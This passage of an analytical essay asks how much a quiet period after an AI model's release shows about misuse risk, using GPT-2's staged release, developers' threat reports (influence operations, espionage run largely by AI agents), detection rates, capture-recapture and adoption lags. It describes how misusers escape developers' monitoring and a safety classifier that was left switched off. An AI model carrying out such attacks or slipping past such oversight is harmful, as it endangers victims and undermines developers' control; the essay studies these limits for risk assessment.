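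The average credibility score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Many readers said they had explained away inaccuracies because the story seemed plausible overall. Some suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought a machine had written it. One reader of a story by the 355-million version objected that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

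OpenAI said that these results made it more inclined to release the full model, since the gain in credibility over the 774-million version seemed small. This argument from marginal risk has two weaknesses. First, the difference of 0.19 points was not statistically significant, but as with Altman and Bland's medical trials, that does not show there was no difference. Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more respondents, and they found that the full model's best stories scored higher than its predecessor's best. Second, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version, which had been the largest public version until August. A developer who compares each version only with the one before can take many small steps without ever having to justify the total increase.

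A disinformation campaign also needs more than credibility. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still difficult to get GPT-2 to produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them. They thought this difficulty gave somebody an incentive to eventually build an easy-to-use service for the task. They considered such a service a substantial threat but couldn't predict when it might appear.

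Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could use GPT-2 for propaganda. They fine-tuned four versions of the model, training each a little further on a narrow set of texts: white-supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist writings, or anarchist writings. They then had each version generate roughly 50 texts beginning with "The greatest danger facing the world today is".

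The fine-tuned models quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to their ideology, with some lapses. In one text, the white-supremacist version attacked Christianity and imperialism for several lines before it returned to attacking Islam. But the Middlebury study showed that people with moderate skills could have used GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda in 2019. If few or none of them did, the reason can't be that the model was incapable of it. They may not have known how, or may not have needed more text than they could write themselves.

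### Whether anyone could recognise the text

OpenAI tried to build detectors that would let platforms recognise GPT-2's text wherever it appeared, which would have made forum monitoring less important. Its simple detector from May looked at which words and pairs of words a text contained. In the least restricted setting, it classified 88 percent of texts correctly for the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74 percent for the largest. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. In another early test, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without adapting the detection method, and accuracy fell to 76 percent. The detector it released in November was itself based on a language model and was about 95 percent accurate on text from the full version.

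An accuracy of 95 percent is too low for finding GPT-2's writing across the internet. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, GPT-2 wrote 1 percent of them, and the detector is wrong 5 percent of the time about both kinds. It would flag 9,500 posts by GPT-2 and 49,500 by people, so more than four in five flags would be wrong. With 99.9 percent accuracy, about one in eleven would be wrong. OpenAI estimated in August that a practical detector would need to be between 99.9 and 99.99 percent accurate, and said in November that its own was not good enough to use alone.

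A whole campaign is easier to detect than a single post. The Middlebury researchers tried a detector built for a similar model, Grover, on their extremist texts. In a small test, it flagged only a few of the fakes but almost never flagged human writing. The researchers pointed out that a network would therefore be suspicious if even 1 or 2 percent of its posts were flagged. If the detector catches 1 percent of fakes, it has a 95 percent chance of flagging at least one post in a campaign of 300. This only helps if somebody suspects the network enough to run the test, and if false alarms are much rarer than 1 percent.

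These detectors can't have added much to the evidence from the quiet period. The best one came out on the same day as the full model, and OpenAI monitored threats by searching for people discussing misuse, which is much easier than finding machine-written text in circulation.

### What nine months of silence supported

How much the silence shows depends on who the misusers are. Suppose, pessimistically, that amateurs would eventually use GPT-2 to build six harmful tools a year, and states would eventually use it to run six covert campaigns a year. Suppose also that, on average over the nine months, half of these eventual misusers were active. If OpenAI would have noticed half of the amateurs' tools, it would have seen about 1.1 on average, with a 32 percent chance of seeing none. If it would have noticed one state campaign in 50, it would have seen about 0.05 on average, with a 96 percent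 chance of seeing none.

These figures are invented, but the contrast between them would hold under most reasonable changes. Someone who initially thought the pessimistic hypothesis and no misuse at all were equally likely should have lowered the probability of the pessimistic hypothesis to about 25 percent for the amateurs and 49 percent for the states. Solaiman and colleagues drew much the same distinction, concluding that threats from the lower tiers were less immediate than they had thought but that sophisticated criminals or states might still be at work undetected.

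Even the conclusion about amateurs needs a qualification, because OpenAI was withholding the full model for most of the period. Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers, since the top tier could build its own model. Those were also the tiers they could observe. If amateurs stayed quiet, they may have had no interest in misusing a text generator, or the version they could get may have been too weak to be worth the trouble, and we can't tell which from nine months without visible misuse.

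The quiet period was only one of OpenAI's reasons for going ahead. It had also seen useful applications, including tools that complete computer code, correct grammar and help people write. Its partners had helped it understand the risks better. By November, withholding the model offered very little protection because other people had built similar ones.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his replication in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible. OpenAI's release of the full model is therefore poor evidence that its staff considered the model harmless, because a developer who still thought it fairly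 dangerous could have made the same decision once others had published something comparable.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many researchers had objected from the start. In tweets that Packt Hub collected in February 2019, the computer scientist Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science, and Mark Riedl said that withholding the model artificially inflated its importance and let OpenAI talk about saving the world. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw the decision to withhold the model as a deliberate effort to create hype, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if they did not think GPT-2 was especially risky.

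A more practical objection was that withholding the model hindered the wrong people. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that another organisation would need up to about $100,000 and at least a couple of months to reproduce the full model. He thought the most likely misuser was a foreign power expanding its existing disinformation campaigns, which could easily afford that, unlike small organisations that might want to study the model or build defences. Howard was sure that people would misuse the technology, but he also valued the delay, and he concluded that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

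Cohen took a firmer line in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), arguing that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own output. The results from OpenAI's detector somewhat weaken this argument, since a model of a different design detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity did.

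OpenAI's defenders mostly argued that practice was valuable. Jack Clark, its policy director, told the magazine that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them if none existed. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, had made a similar case in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He called GPT-2 a good toy example, with real but limited consequences, and thought it better to work out the rules on such a case than to wait for a really dangerous one. He also expected somebody to put a comparable model online within a few months, which is roughly what happened.

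Quiet months don't show that a rehearsal was a mistake, but OpenAI had also said it was withholding GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use. Someone who took that as a prediction of serious harm in 2019 could reasonably have less confidence in it afterwards, at least for the kinds of harm that would have been visible. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had adopted a staged release for Grover, came close to this position when he praised the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

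### What came to light later

Publicly documented misuse of GPT-2 itself is scarce. The closest thing to a follow-up is an essay Clark published in June 2024, while working at Anthropic, in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He wrote that every kind of misuse on the 2019 list had since happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less serious effects than he and his colleagues had expected. He did not name a case involving GPT-2. He thought the most disruptive use of language models so far was the mass production of low-grade text to make money online, which had not been on the list.

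Clark's explanation was that OpenAI had asked what a malicious version of itself would do with GPT-2, although few organisations had comparable skills. He thought misuse at scale required interfaces that anyone could use, such as ChatGPT. This fits Solaiman and colleagues' 2019 warning about easy-to-use services. But Clark relied on publicly known misuse, so his essay is better evidence about spammers and amateurs than about any government that used GPT-2 skilfully without being noticed.

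OpenAI's experience with its hosted models also suggests that it had been watching for a somewhat different kind of misuse from what occurred. In 2022, OpenAI reported that its early risk assessments had emphasized influence operations, but that the misuse it later found included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. It could see these cases because GPT-3 and its successors, unlike GPT-2, ran on OpenAI's own service.

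The staged release did not keep the capability scarce for long. Clark cited a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train, and calculated that by 2024 it would cost around $250. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at about $20. Clark also suspected that the staged release had led to more replications, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That is plausible and fits Leahy's original announcement, but nobody can observe how many groups would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had released the full model immediately.

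The argument started again in March 2025, when OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as a case of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI attributed this caution to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap, for which the company could only practise. Miles Brundage, who had helped to lead the work on the release and had since left OpenAI, disagreed. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage said nothing about the release had depended on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, as it says it does today.

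The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The original announcement is about fake text, spam and publication norms, and it does not mention a leap. OpenAI has a point that the release was practice, since Clark had said openly that it was meant to provide an example for the development of much more powerful AI. But people can practice for a gradual danger as well as a sudden one.

Brundage's larger worry was that OpenAI was setting a burden of proof that required "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before people could act on a concern. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to release the full model in February 2019 unless it could already show misuse. OpenAI's only systematic way to find misuse was to read public forums, where the actors it worried about most were unlikely to post.

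## How much misuse anyone can detect

The probability of detecting misuse, d, varies between groups of misusers, as it did after GPT-2's release. It also varies between hosted and open-weight models, and between kinds of harm.

### Four steps from harm to report

For a case of misuse to count against a particular model, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part in it, connect it to that model, and report it before the period ends. The chance that all four steps happen, d, is the product of their individual chances, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. If every step has an 80 percent chance, d is 41 percent, and if every step has a 50 percent chance, it falls to 6 percent.

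The values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Type of misuse and observer | Harm noticed | AI recognised | Model identified | Reported within a year | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with an open-weight model, seen by victims and police | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.5% |
| Fraud with a hosted model, seen by its developer | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Mass-casualty attack, seen by everyone | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 38% |

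Most victims of fraud eventually notice that their money is gone, but they can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote the message that fooled them. The developer of a hosted model knows which model a customer is using, but it has to work out whether the customer is committing fraud, and it may never tell the public what it finds.

A claim that AI in general hasn't caused a wave of fraud requires fewer steps than a claim that GLM-5.3 in particular has done little harm, because only the second depends on knowing which model the fraudsters used.

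### What the developers of hosted models see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports about misuse they have found on their own services. Google's January 2025 report on Gemini described government-backed hackers who mostly used the models for routine work such as research, translation and fixing code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fake dating apps, surveillance systems and weapons software.

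Developers can sometimes see failed attempts that would be nearly invisible to anyone else. One group in northern Yemen used Anthropic's model Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and when the test apparently failed, it asked Claude within hours to work out why. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, and they might never have heard of this test.

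Developers can find misuse hard to recognise even when they can read the prompts. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that a meaningful share of threat activity consists of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context, such as translating a text or creating a website. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes the same difficulty in biology, where work on a vaccine can look like work on a weapon. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team developing software for a swarm of attack drones, but the team had used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

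Developers also depend on tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating the network after a lead from WhatsApp.

Sometimes a safeguard isn't running at all. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers, programs meant to block help with biological weapons, did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A count of the requests these classifiers blocked on those platforms during those 11 months would have been zero, whatever the contractors had asked for.

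Threat reports are also a poor basis for estimating how common misuse is. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warned that they were not typical. None of them involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers. The absence of other cases is better evidence than a lack of newspaper stories, because Anthropic can examine how people use these models. But Fable and Mythos have extra safeguards, so this is only weak evidence about equally capable open-weight models.

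Developers see what people ask a model for more clearly than what happens afterwards. OpenAI found a China-linked campaign against American data centres, but no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. The February update of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, mainly because some accounts were more popular. A long list of banned accounts is therefore good evidence that people are trying to misuse a model, but much weaker evidence that they are doing serious harm.

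### Seven invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes an influence operation based in Iran, which the company called Bogus Bylines. The operators invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and set up social media profiles for several.

*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that the operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to assess the draft against a particular publication's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions, the operators approved them, and ChatGPT wrote a covering email to the editor. OpenAI found that roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets had published or syndicated almost 100 of their articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The earliest appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026,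 and they became more frequent after war broke out between the United States and Iran.

Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, calls the articles fabricated news stories. The authors were certainly fabricated, but as Mina points out, the arguments were not necessarily false. An article could make a legitimate criticism of American policy while hiding who had prepared it, and a fact-checker could have approved every sentence without noticing any misuse.

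One column, published under the invented name Ervin B. Hoskins, appeared in the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The newspaper's publisher, David Adlerstein, had received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. He found the column thoughtful and did not check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception either. Ahmed quotes Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, as saying that the operation's copy "looked and felt and read authentic".

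The social media companies could see more than the editors could. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that the name of another invented journalist, Michael Harrison, had come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign. Instagram's public account information placed Hoskins in Iran, so a suspicious editor could have learned that he was probably not an American freelancer. Only OpenAI, which had the operators' instructions to ChatGPT, could discover that ChatGPT had helped with his columns.

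OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August but did not publish its report until October, 15 months after the first article. Someone who searched the public record in July 2026 for AI-assisted propaganda in established outlets would probably have missed this operation, although some of its articles had been online for a year.

How much harm the operation did is less clear. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the operation's social media comments 2 on its six-step scale for the impact of influence operations. One outlet that shared the articles had nearly two million followers on Facebook. Most of the comments got a few likes, many from the operation's own accounts. The operators judged their success by the number of views on the posts they commented on, a measure OpenAI called misleading. OpenAI could not say who was behind the operation, though it resembled the work of companies that run opinion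 campaigns for money.

In the same report, OpenAI described a Russian operation that ran a supposed think tank in Latin America. The think tank's local employees apparently did not know they were working for a Russian group.

### After the weights are public

If the Iranian operators had used an open-weight model on their own computers, Meta might still have noticed Michael Harrison, but no developer would have seen the instructions they gave the model. Researchers might then have recorded an Iranian campaign with fake journalists and never learned that AI was involved.

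Anthropic found a related case in Mali. A customer, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on the service's premises with local models, so Anthropic's ban on the customer did not affect it, and Anthropic cannot see how the service uses it. The public knows about the platform's use of AI because the customer used a hosted model to program it.

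Misuse of open-weight models can sometimes be detected. Many people use these models through companies that run them on rented computers, and those companies could look for misuse among their customers. Some misuse also produces material that investigators can collect and examine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so nobody can reasonably claim a quiet period for that harm. It is much harder to tell which model someone used to plan a fraud or analyse stolen documents.

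The people who can do the most with the largest open-weight models may also be the hardest to observe. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that these models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and alter, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. OpenAI could barely observe such actors after it released GPT-2.

We can use the invented values of d from the table to see how much this matters. Suppose a model leads to either 20 frauds a year or one, both rates are equally likely at first, and everyone who will misuse the model starts immediately. For a hosted model with a d of 20 percent, a silent year lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to 2 percent. For an open-weight model with a d of 2.5 percent, a silent year lowers it only to 38 percent.

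The difference in monitoring can also distort comparisons between the two kinds of model. Suppose that criminals commit 400 frauds with hosted models and 600 with open-weight models. With the same values of d, the public would hear about 80 of the hosted-model frauds and 15 of the open-weight ones. Hosted models would account for 84 percent of the known cases but only 40 percent of all cases. Someone who looked only at the known cases would conclude that open-weight models were much safer, even though criminals used them more.

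However, poor visibility doesn't show that there is a lot of hidden misuse. Someone who had good reasons to expect little misuse can still expect little.

### What incident databases record

Public incident databases mostly depend on the press, which limits how far they can make up for developers' secrecy. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI. Its editors decide whether each submission is a new incident or another report of a known one, and most entries are based on news articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news coverage.

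These databases are good for showing that a type of harm happens, but poor for showing how often. They miss incidents that nobody reports and crimes that journalists cover without knowing that AI was involved.

Even recorded cases can be counted in different ways. Bogus Bylines could reasonably be counted as one incident, seven invented people or almost 100 articles. A researcher could date it to October 2026, when OpenAI reported it, or to July 2025, when the first article appeared. Using the earlier date would mean revising the record for 2025, which had looked quieter without it.

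Changes in press attention can make recorded misuse fall while actual misuse rises. Suppose AI-assisted scams are new, 1,000 happen in a year, and journalists write about 5 percent of them. A database that collects every story gets 50 entries. The next year there are 2,000 scams, but they are no longer news, and journalists write about 2 percent. The database gets 40 entries, so recorded scams fall by a fifth while actual scams double. A shocking case can instead push the recorded count up, because reporters start looking for similar cases they would previously have ignored.

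Databases also provide less independent confirmation of the threat reports than you might expect from the number of articles. Several outlets wrote about ChatGPT's role in Bogus Bylines, but they learned of it from OpenAI. The *Washington Post* did find out for itself how the Hoskins column had reached Florida. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed the case, databases would probably have had no articles about ChatGPT's role to collect.

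### Estimating the unseen from two lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists can catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, with two overlapping lists of patients to estimate how many patients are on neither list.

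The same could work for AI misuse. Suppose that in one year an AI developer lists 60 influence operations that used its model, a social media company independently lists 40 of them, and 12 are on both lists. The developer found 12 of the company's 40, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all such operations, there were 60 / 0.3 = 200. The general formula is

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both lists

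The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different operations, so an estimated 112 are on neither. The calculation also gives an estimate of how much the developer detects, which arguments about quiet periods usually lack.

The method assumes that both lists cover the same population over the same period, that analysts can tell when two entries describe the same operation, and that every operation has the same chance of getting onto a given list. It also assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. This last assumption is probably false for AI misuse, because companies share leads, as WhatsApp did with OpenAI. Suppose the social media company found six of the 12 shared operations only because the developer told it about them. Without those tips, its list would have 34 operations, six of them shared, and the estimate would be 60 × 34 / 6 = 340 instead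 of 200.

Differences between operations usually make the estimated total too small, because both companies easily find the clumsy ones and their lists overlap a lot. If the companies tend to catch different kinds of operation, their lists overlap little and the estimate is too large. An operation that neither company could find does not affect the calculation, so the estimate leaves out the best-hidden ones.

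Different companies' findings do sometimes overlap. Michael Harrison turned up in both Meta's investigation and OpenAI's, and Microsoft had described one of the methods of a Russian espionage group two months before Anthropic reported on the group's use of Claude. But outsiders can't do the calculation with a few published case studies. Companies would have to compare complete lists, including cases they considered not interesting enough to publish, and record which ones began with a tip from another company.

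Capture-recapture doesn't work directly on a completely quiet period, because two empty lists have no overlap to measure. Researchers could still use it to estimate how much of a more common harm, such as fraud, the observers detect. That would be a rough guide to how much of a rarer harm they would detect, if the rarer harm leaves similar traces.

### Harms too large to miss

People who find a quiet period reassuring can reply that noticing the worst harms doesn't require this kind of investigation. If an open-weight model helped someone kill thousands of people, others would notice the deaths whether or not the developer could see the prompts.

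This is right for mass-casualty attacks, and the argument is stronger than the 38 percent in the table suggests. That figure is the chance that people would both notice an attack and trace it to a model in time. But if there has been no mass-casualty biological attack of any kind, there has been no AI-assisted one, so only the chance of noticing an attack matters, and that is close to 1. A quiet year may still be weak evidence about such attacks, but only because they are rare.

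Smaller attacks are easier to mistake for accidents. In 1984, followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh deliberately gave 751 people in Oregon food poisoning. Health officials at first blamed restaurant workers' hygiene, and the real cause emerged only about a year later. Nobody died, and investigators would surely have looked harder if hundreds had.

Even attempts at mass killing can go unnoticed if they fail. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The authorities learned what had happened only after the sect's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Anyone who concluded in 1994 that no group was attempting such attacks, because none were known, would have been wrong. Likewise, the lack of successful AI-assisted attacks is poor evidence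 that nobody is trying.

Large-scale espionage can succeed unnoticed because the victim still has the original files. The Russian group in Anthropic's report targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and embassies, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from an authority in North Africa. Governments that discover such a theft often have reasons to keep it secret.

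Other victims know that they have been attacked but not how. Anthropic describes a theft by people it suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who took login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. A company that discovered such a theft would know that somebody had got in, but might not be able to tell that AI agents had done it. Criminals were stealing data on this scale long before they had AI agents, so even a huge, widely reported breach may never be counted as AI misuse.

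## How long misuse takes to follow a capability

Even with perfect monitoring, observers would see no incidents until someone misused the model. The delay between a model's release and its misuse, called the adoption lag, may be a few days for hackers who already break into servers and years for a gang that has to learn new skills. If lags are long, a quiet first year mostly shows that people have not started misusing the model yet.

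### What has to happen first

A would-be misuser has to learn that the tool exists and what it can do. This can happen quickly, but people who have heard of a tool may still be far from using it, as were the forum users who talked about misusing GPT-2.

Somebody also has to package the capability for people without technical skill. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, has tracked this process for AI-made images. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes single applications that now do what used to take several tools and some expertise.

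The tool then has to fit into an existing operation. A fraudster with a perfect copy of someone's voice still needs phone numbers, a believable story and a bank account that doesn't lead the police back to him. Finally, the new method has to work better than the old one. A gang that makes good money from copying and pasting the same text message has little reason to change.

Packaging differs from the other stages because one person can do it for everybody. Misuse may therefore stay rare for years and then spread within weeks once somebody publishes a working tool.

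### How much of the watching counts

The exposure share F, the average fraction of eventual misusers who have begun, measures how much these delays weaken the evidence from a quiet period. The simplest assumption is that lags are exponentially distributed, which means that someone who hasn't begun is equally likely to begin in any given week, however long they have already waited. If the mean lag is τ years, the fraction who have begun after t years is 1 − e^(−t/τ). Averaging this over a period of T years gives

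F = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−t/τ)) dt = 1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))

Suppose the mean lag is two years and observers watch for nine months, so that τ is 2 and T is 0.75. Then T/τ is 0.375, and by the end of the nine months 1 − e^(−0.375), or about 31 percent, of the eventual misusers have begun. The average share over the whole period, F, is lower because almost nobody had begun in the early weeks. It is 1 − 2.67 × 0.313, or about 0.17. Nine months of watching therefore provide only about as much evidence as six and a half weeks would if all the eventual misusers were already active.

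| Mean lag | Nine months of watching count for | Three years of watching count for |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 8 months | 35 months |
| Six months | 4.3 months | 30 months |
| Two years | 1.5 months | 17 months |
| Five years | 0.6 months | 9 months |

When the lag is long, the later months of a quiet period provide far more evidence than the early ones. If the mean lag is two years, extending the watch from 9 to 18 months raises its value from 1.5 months to 5.3.

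A long lag between release and misuse can turn a quiet period from good evidence of low risk into almost none. In the earlier example, a model leads to either 2 incidents a year or 0.1, both rates are initially equally likely, and every incident is detected. If all misusers start immediately, nine months without an incident lower the probability of the high rate from 50 percent to 19 percent. If they start after a mean lag of two years, the same nine months lower it only to 44 percent.

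Even this probably overstates how much the quiet period tells us, because an exponential lag lets some people begin on the first day. Hardly anyone could if everyone had to complete four stages in sequence. Suppose the time for each stage is exponentially distributed with a mean of six months, so that the mean lag is still two years. F for nine months then drops from 0.17 to 0.016, and the nine months count for about four days. Real misusers can often skip a stage, so for most harms F should lie between these two values.

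The first misuse can come much sooner than the mean lag suggests. If 100 groups act independently, and each starts after an exponentially distributed lag with a mean of two years, the first should start after about a week on average. An early case is therefore poor evidence that most misusers start quickly. Lag alone also can't easily explain a long quiet period if many people want to misuse the tool and observers would notice when they did.

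### People who never start

Some people will never misuse a capability, no matter how long they have it. Their old methods may be cheaper, or they may not want what the tool produces. Very few people want to start an epidemic, for example, which is one reason biological attackers are rare.

In the formula for expected incidents, λ, the eventual incident rate, is lower if some people never start misusing the capability, and F is lower if some start late. When the watch T is much shorter than the mean lag τ, F is roughly T/(2τ), so for a given watch the expected number of incidents depends on the ratio λ/τ. Halving the number of eventual misusers then has almost the same effect on what observers see as doubling the mean lag.

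Suppose a criminal gang is equally likely to adopt a capability late, after a mean lag of two years, or never to adopt it, and that observers would certainly notice if it did. After t quiet years, the probability that the gang will never adopt it is 1/(1 + e^(−t/2)), which is 59 percent after nine months, 73 percent after two years and 95 percent after six. For most of the first two years, then, the observers learn little about whether the gang ever will.

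Watching many gangs doesn't solve the problem. If 100 gangs will all eventually adopt a tool, with a mean lag of ten years, about seven will have adopted it after nine months. If only 20 gangs will ever adopt it, with a mean lag of two years, about six will have done so by then. The counts are close because in both cases about ten gangs a year adopt the tool at first. After ten years the counts are 63 and 20. Someone who has to decide in the first year whether the tool is a serious problem would therefore learn almost nothing from the count about which case they are in.

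Sceptics have a strong argument that criminals had practical reasons for not using the tool in its first year, and that those reasons will probably still hold in the fifth. They can also fairly object that anyone can explain away a quiet period by claiming a long lag. Anyone who blames the lag should therefore say how long they expect it to be. If they say two years and six well-observed years pass quietly, they should mostly give up the claim. Changing the estimate to ten years at that point would be cheating, unless they had an independent reason to expect a longer lag.

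The argument is limited because people who reject a tool are judging its current price and quality. A spammer who decides one model isn't worth the trouble may still use a cheaper or better one.

Observers can sometimes tell sooner whether a gang will adopt a tool late or never by looking at what it does before it causes harm. A gang that is slowly adopting a tool will probably test it, ask for help with it or buy access to someone else's packaged version. If gangs have tried the tool and gone back to their old methods, that is much better evidence that they won't adopt it than if nobody has seen them using it.

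### Sexual imagery and cloned voices

Sexual imagery is the clearest case of quick misuse. The open-weight image model Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. The IWF began monitoring AI in early 2023, and its analysts saw the first AI-made abuse images that spring, seven to nine months after the release. If the images came from Stable Diffusion or something built on it, the first offender took at most that long to misuse it. Some offenders may have started within days, since the analysts had only just begun to look.

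Video took longer. The IWF recorded two AI-made abuse videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025, according to The Japan Times (2025). The totals for the full years were 13 and 3,443. Anyone who concluded from the figures in July 2024 that offenders had little interest in AI video would have been badly wrong within a year. We can't tell how much of that year was adoption lag, because video generators were also improving quickly. Offenders may have been waiting for good enough tools rather than learning to use the ones they had.

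The number of still images did not rise as steadily. The IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 images and videos in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found only 4,512 still images in 2025, then 6,310 in the first half of 2026. The fall in 2025 could reflect offenders moving to video, or what analysts happened to find, and it would have been a mistake to conclude from it that the problem was fading.

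Reports from victims have grown too. A British service lets children report sexual images of themselves for removal. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), the service received 420 reports of images the children believed were faked or manipulated in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Offenders making sexual images can skip most of the stages, because they want the image itself and don't need accomplices or a way to receive money.

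Voice-clone fraud shows that the first case of a misuse can come long before the misuse becomes common. In March 2019, fraudsters phoned the head of a British energy company, apparently using AI to imitate his German boss's voice, and got him to transfer about $243,000. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the case that August, based on an account from the company's insurer. Such frauds remained rare for several years.

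In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs opened a service that could clone a voice from a short recording. Within days the company reported increasing misuse, though much of what became public was celebrities' voices reading offensive texts rather than fraud. In March the US Federal Trade Commission warned families about callers who used cloned voices to pose as relatives in trouble. The warning doesn't show how common such calls were, but it came only about two months after the launch, while the launch came nearly four years after the British case. This suggests that much of the delay was due to the lack of an easy-to-use service.

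### From one espionage campaign to ordinary crime

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic first offered Claude Code in February 2025, detected the campaign about seven months later, in mid-September, and disclosed it two months after that. It also released stronger models during those seven months, so the hackers may have spent part of the time waiting for a model that was good enough.

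Criminals soon began using AI in their attacks too. In early 2026, security researchers at Cisco Talos discovered a Chinese-speaking crime group that was using AI at several stages of its attacks on web servers, from finding targets to keeping access after a break-in. The group combined AI-written scripts and step-by-step plans with well-known hacking tools that anyone can download. Cisco Talos judged that this let attackers run complex operations on a larger scale with less expertise. By August, Anthropic had also found the data theft that it linked to ShinyHunters.

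These are the dates when somebody discovered the misuse, so the groups may have started earlier. They still suggest that hackers take up AI much faster than fraudsters took up cloned voices. Hackers already write code and have victims, accomplices and ways to make money from a break-in, so an agent that writes code fits into their work with few changes.

Özcan and colleagues write that misuse of open-weight models can spread almost immediately after release. The record on sexual images and hacking makes that plausible for some harms. Where it is true, a quiet year is stronger evidence than they allow, because people who wanted to misuse the model would have had time to begin. Someone who expects a particular kind of misuse to begin at once can't also dismiss a long silence about it by saying that misusers are slow.

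### The PHP flaws of October 2026

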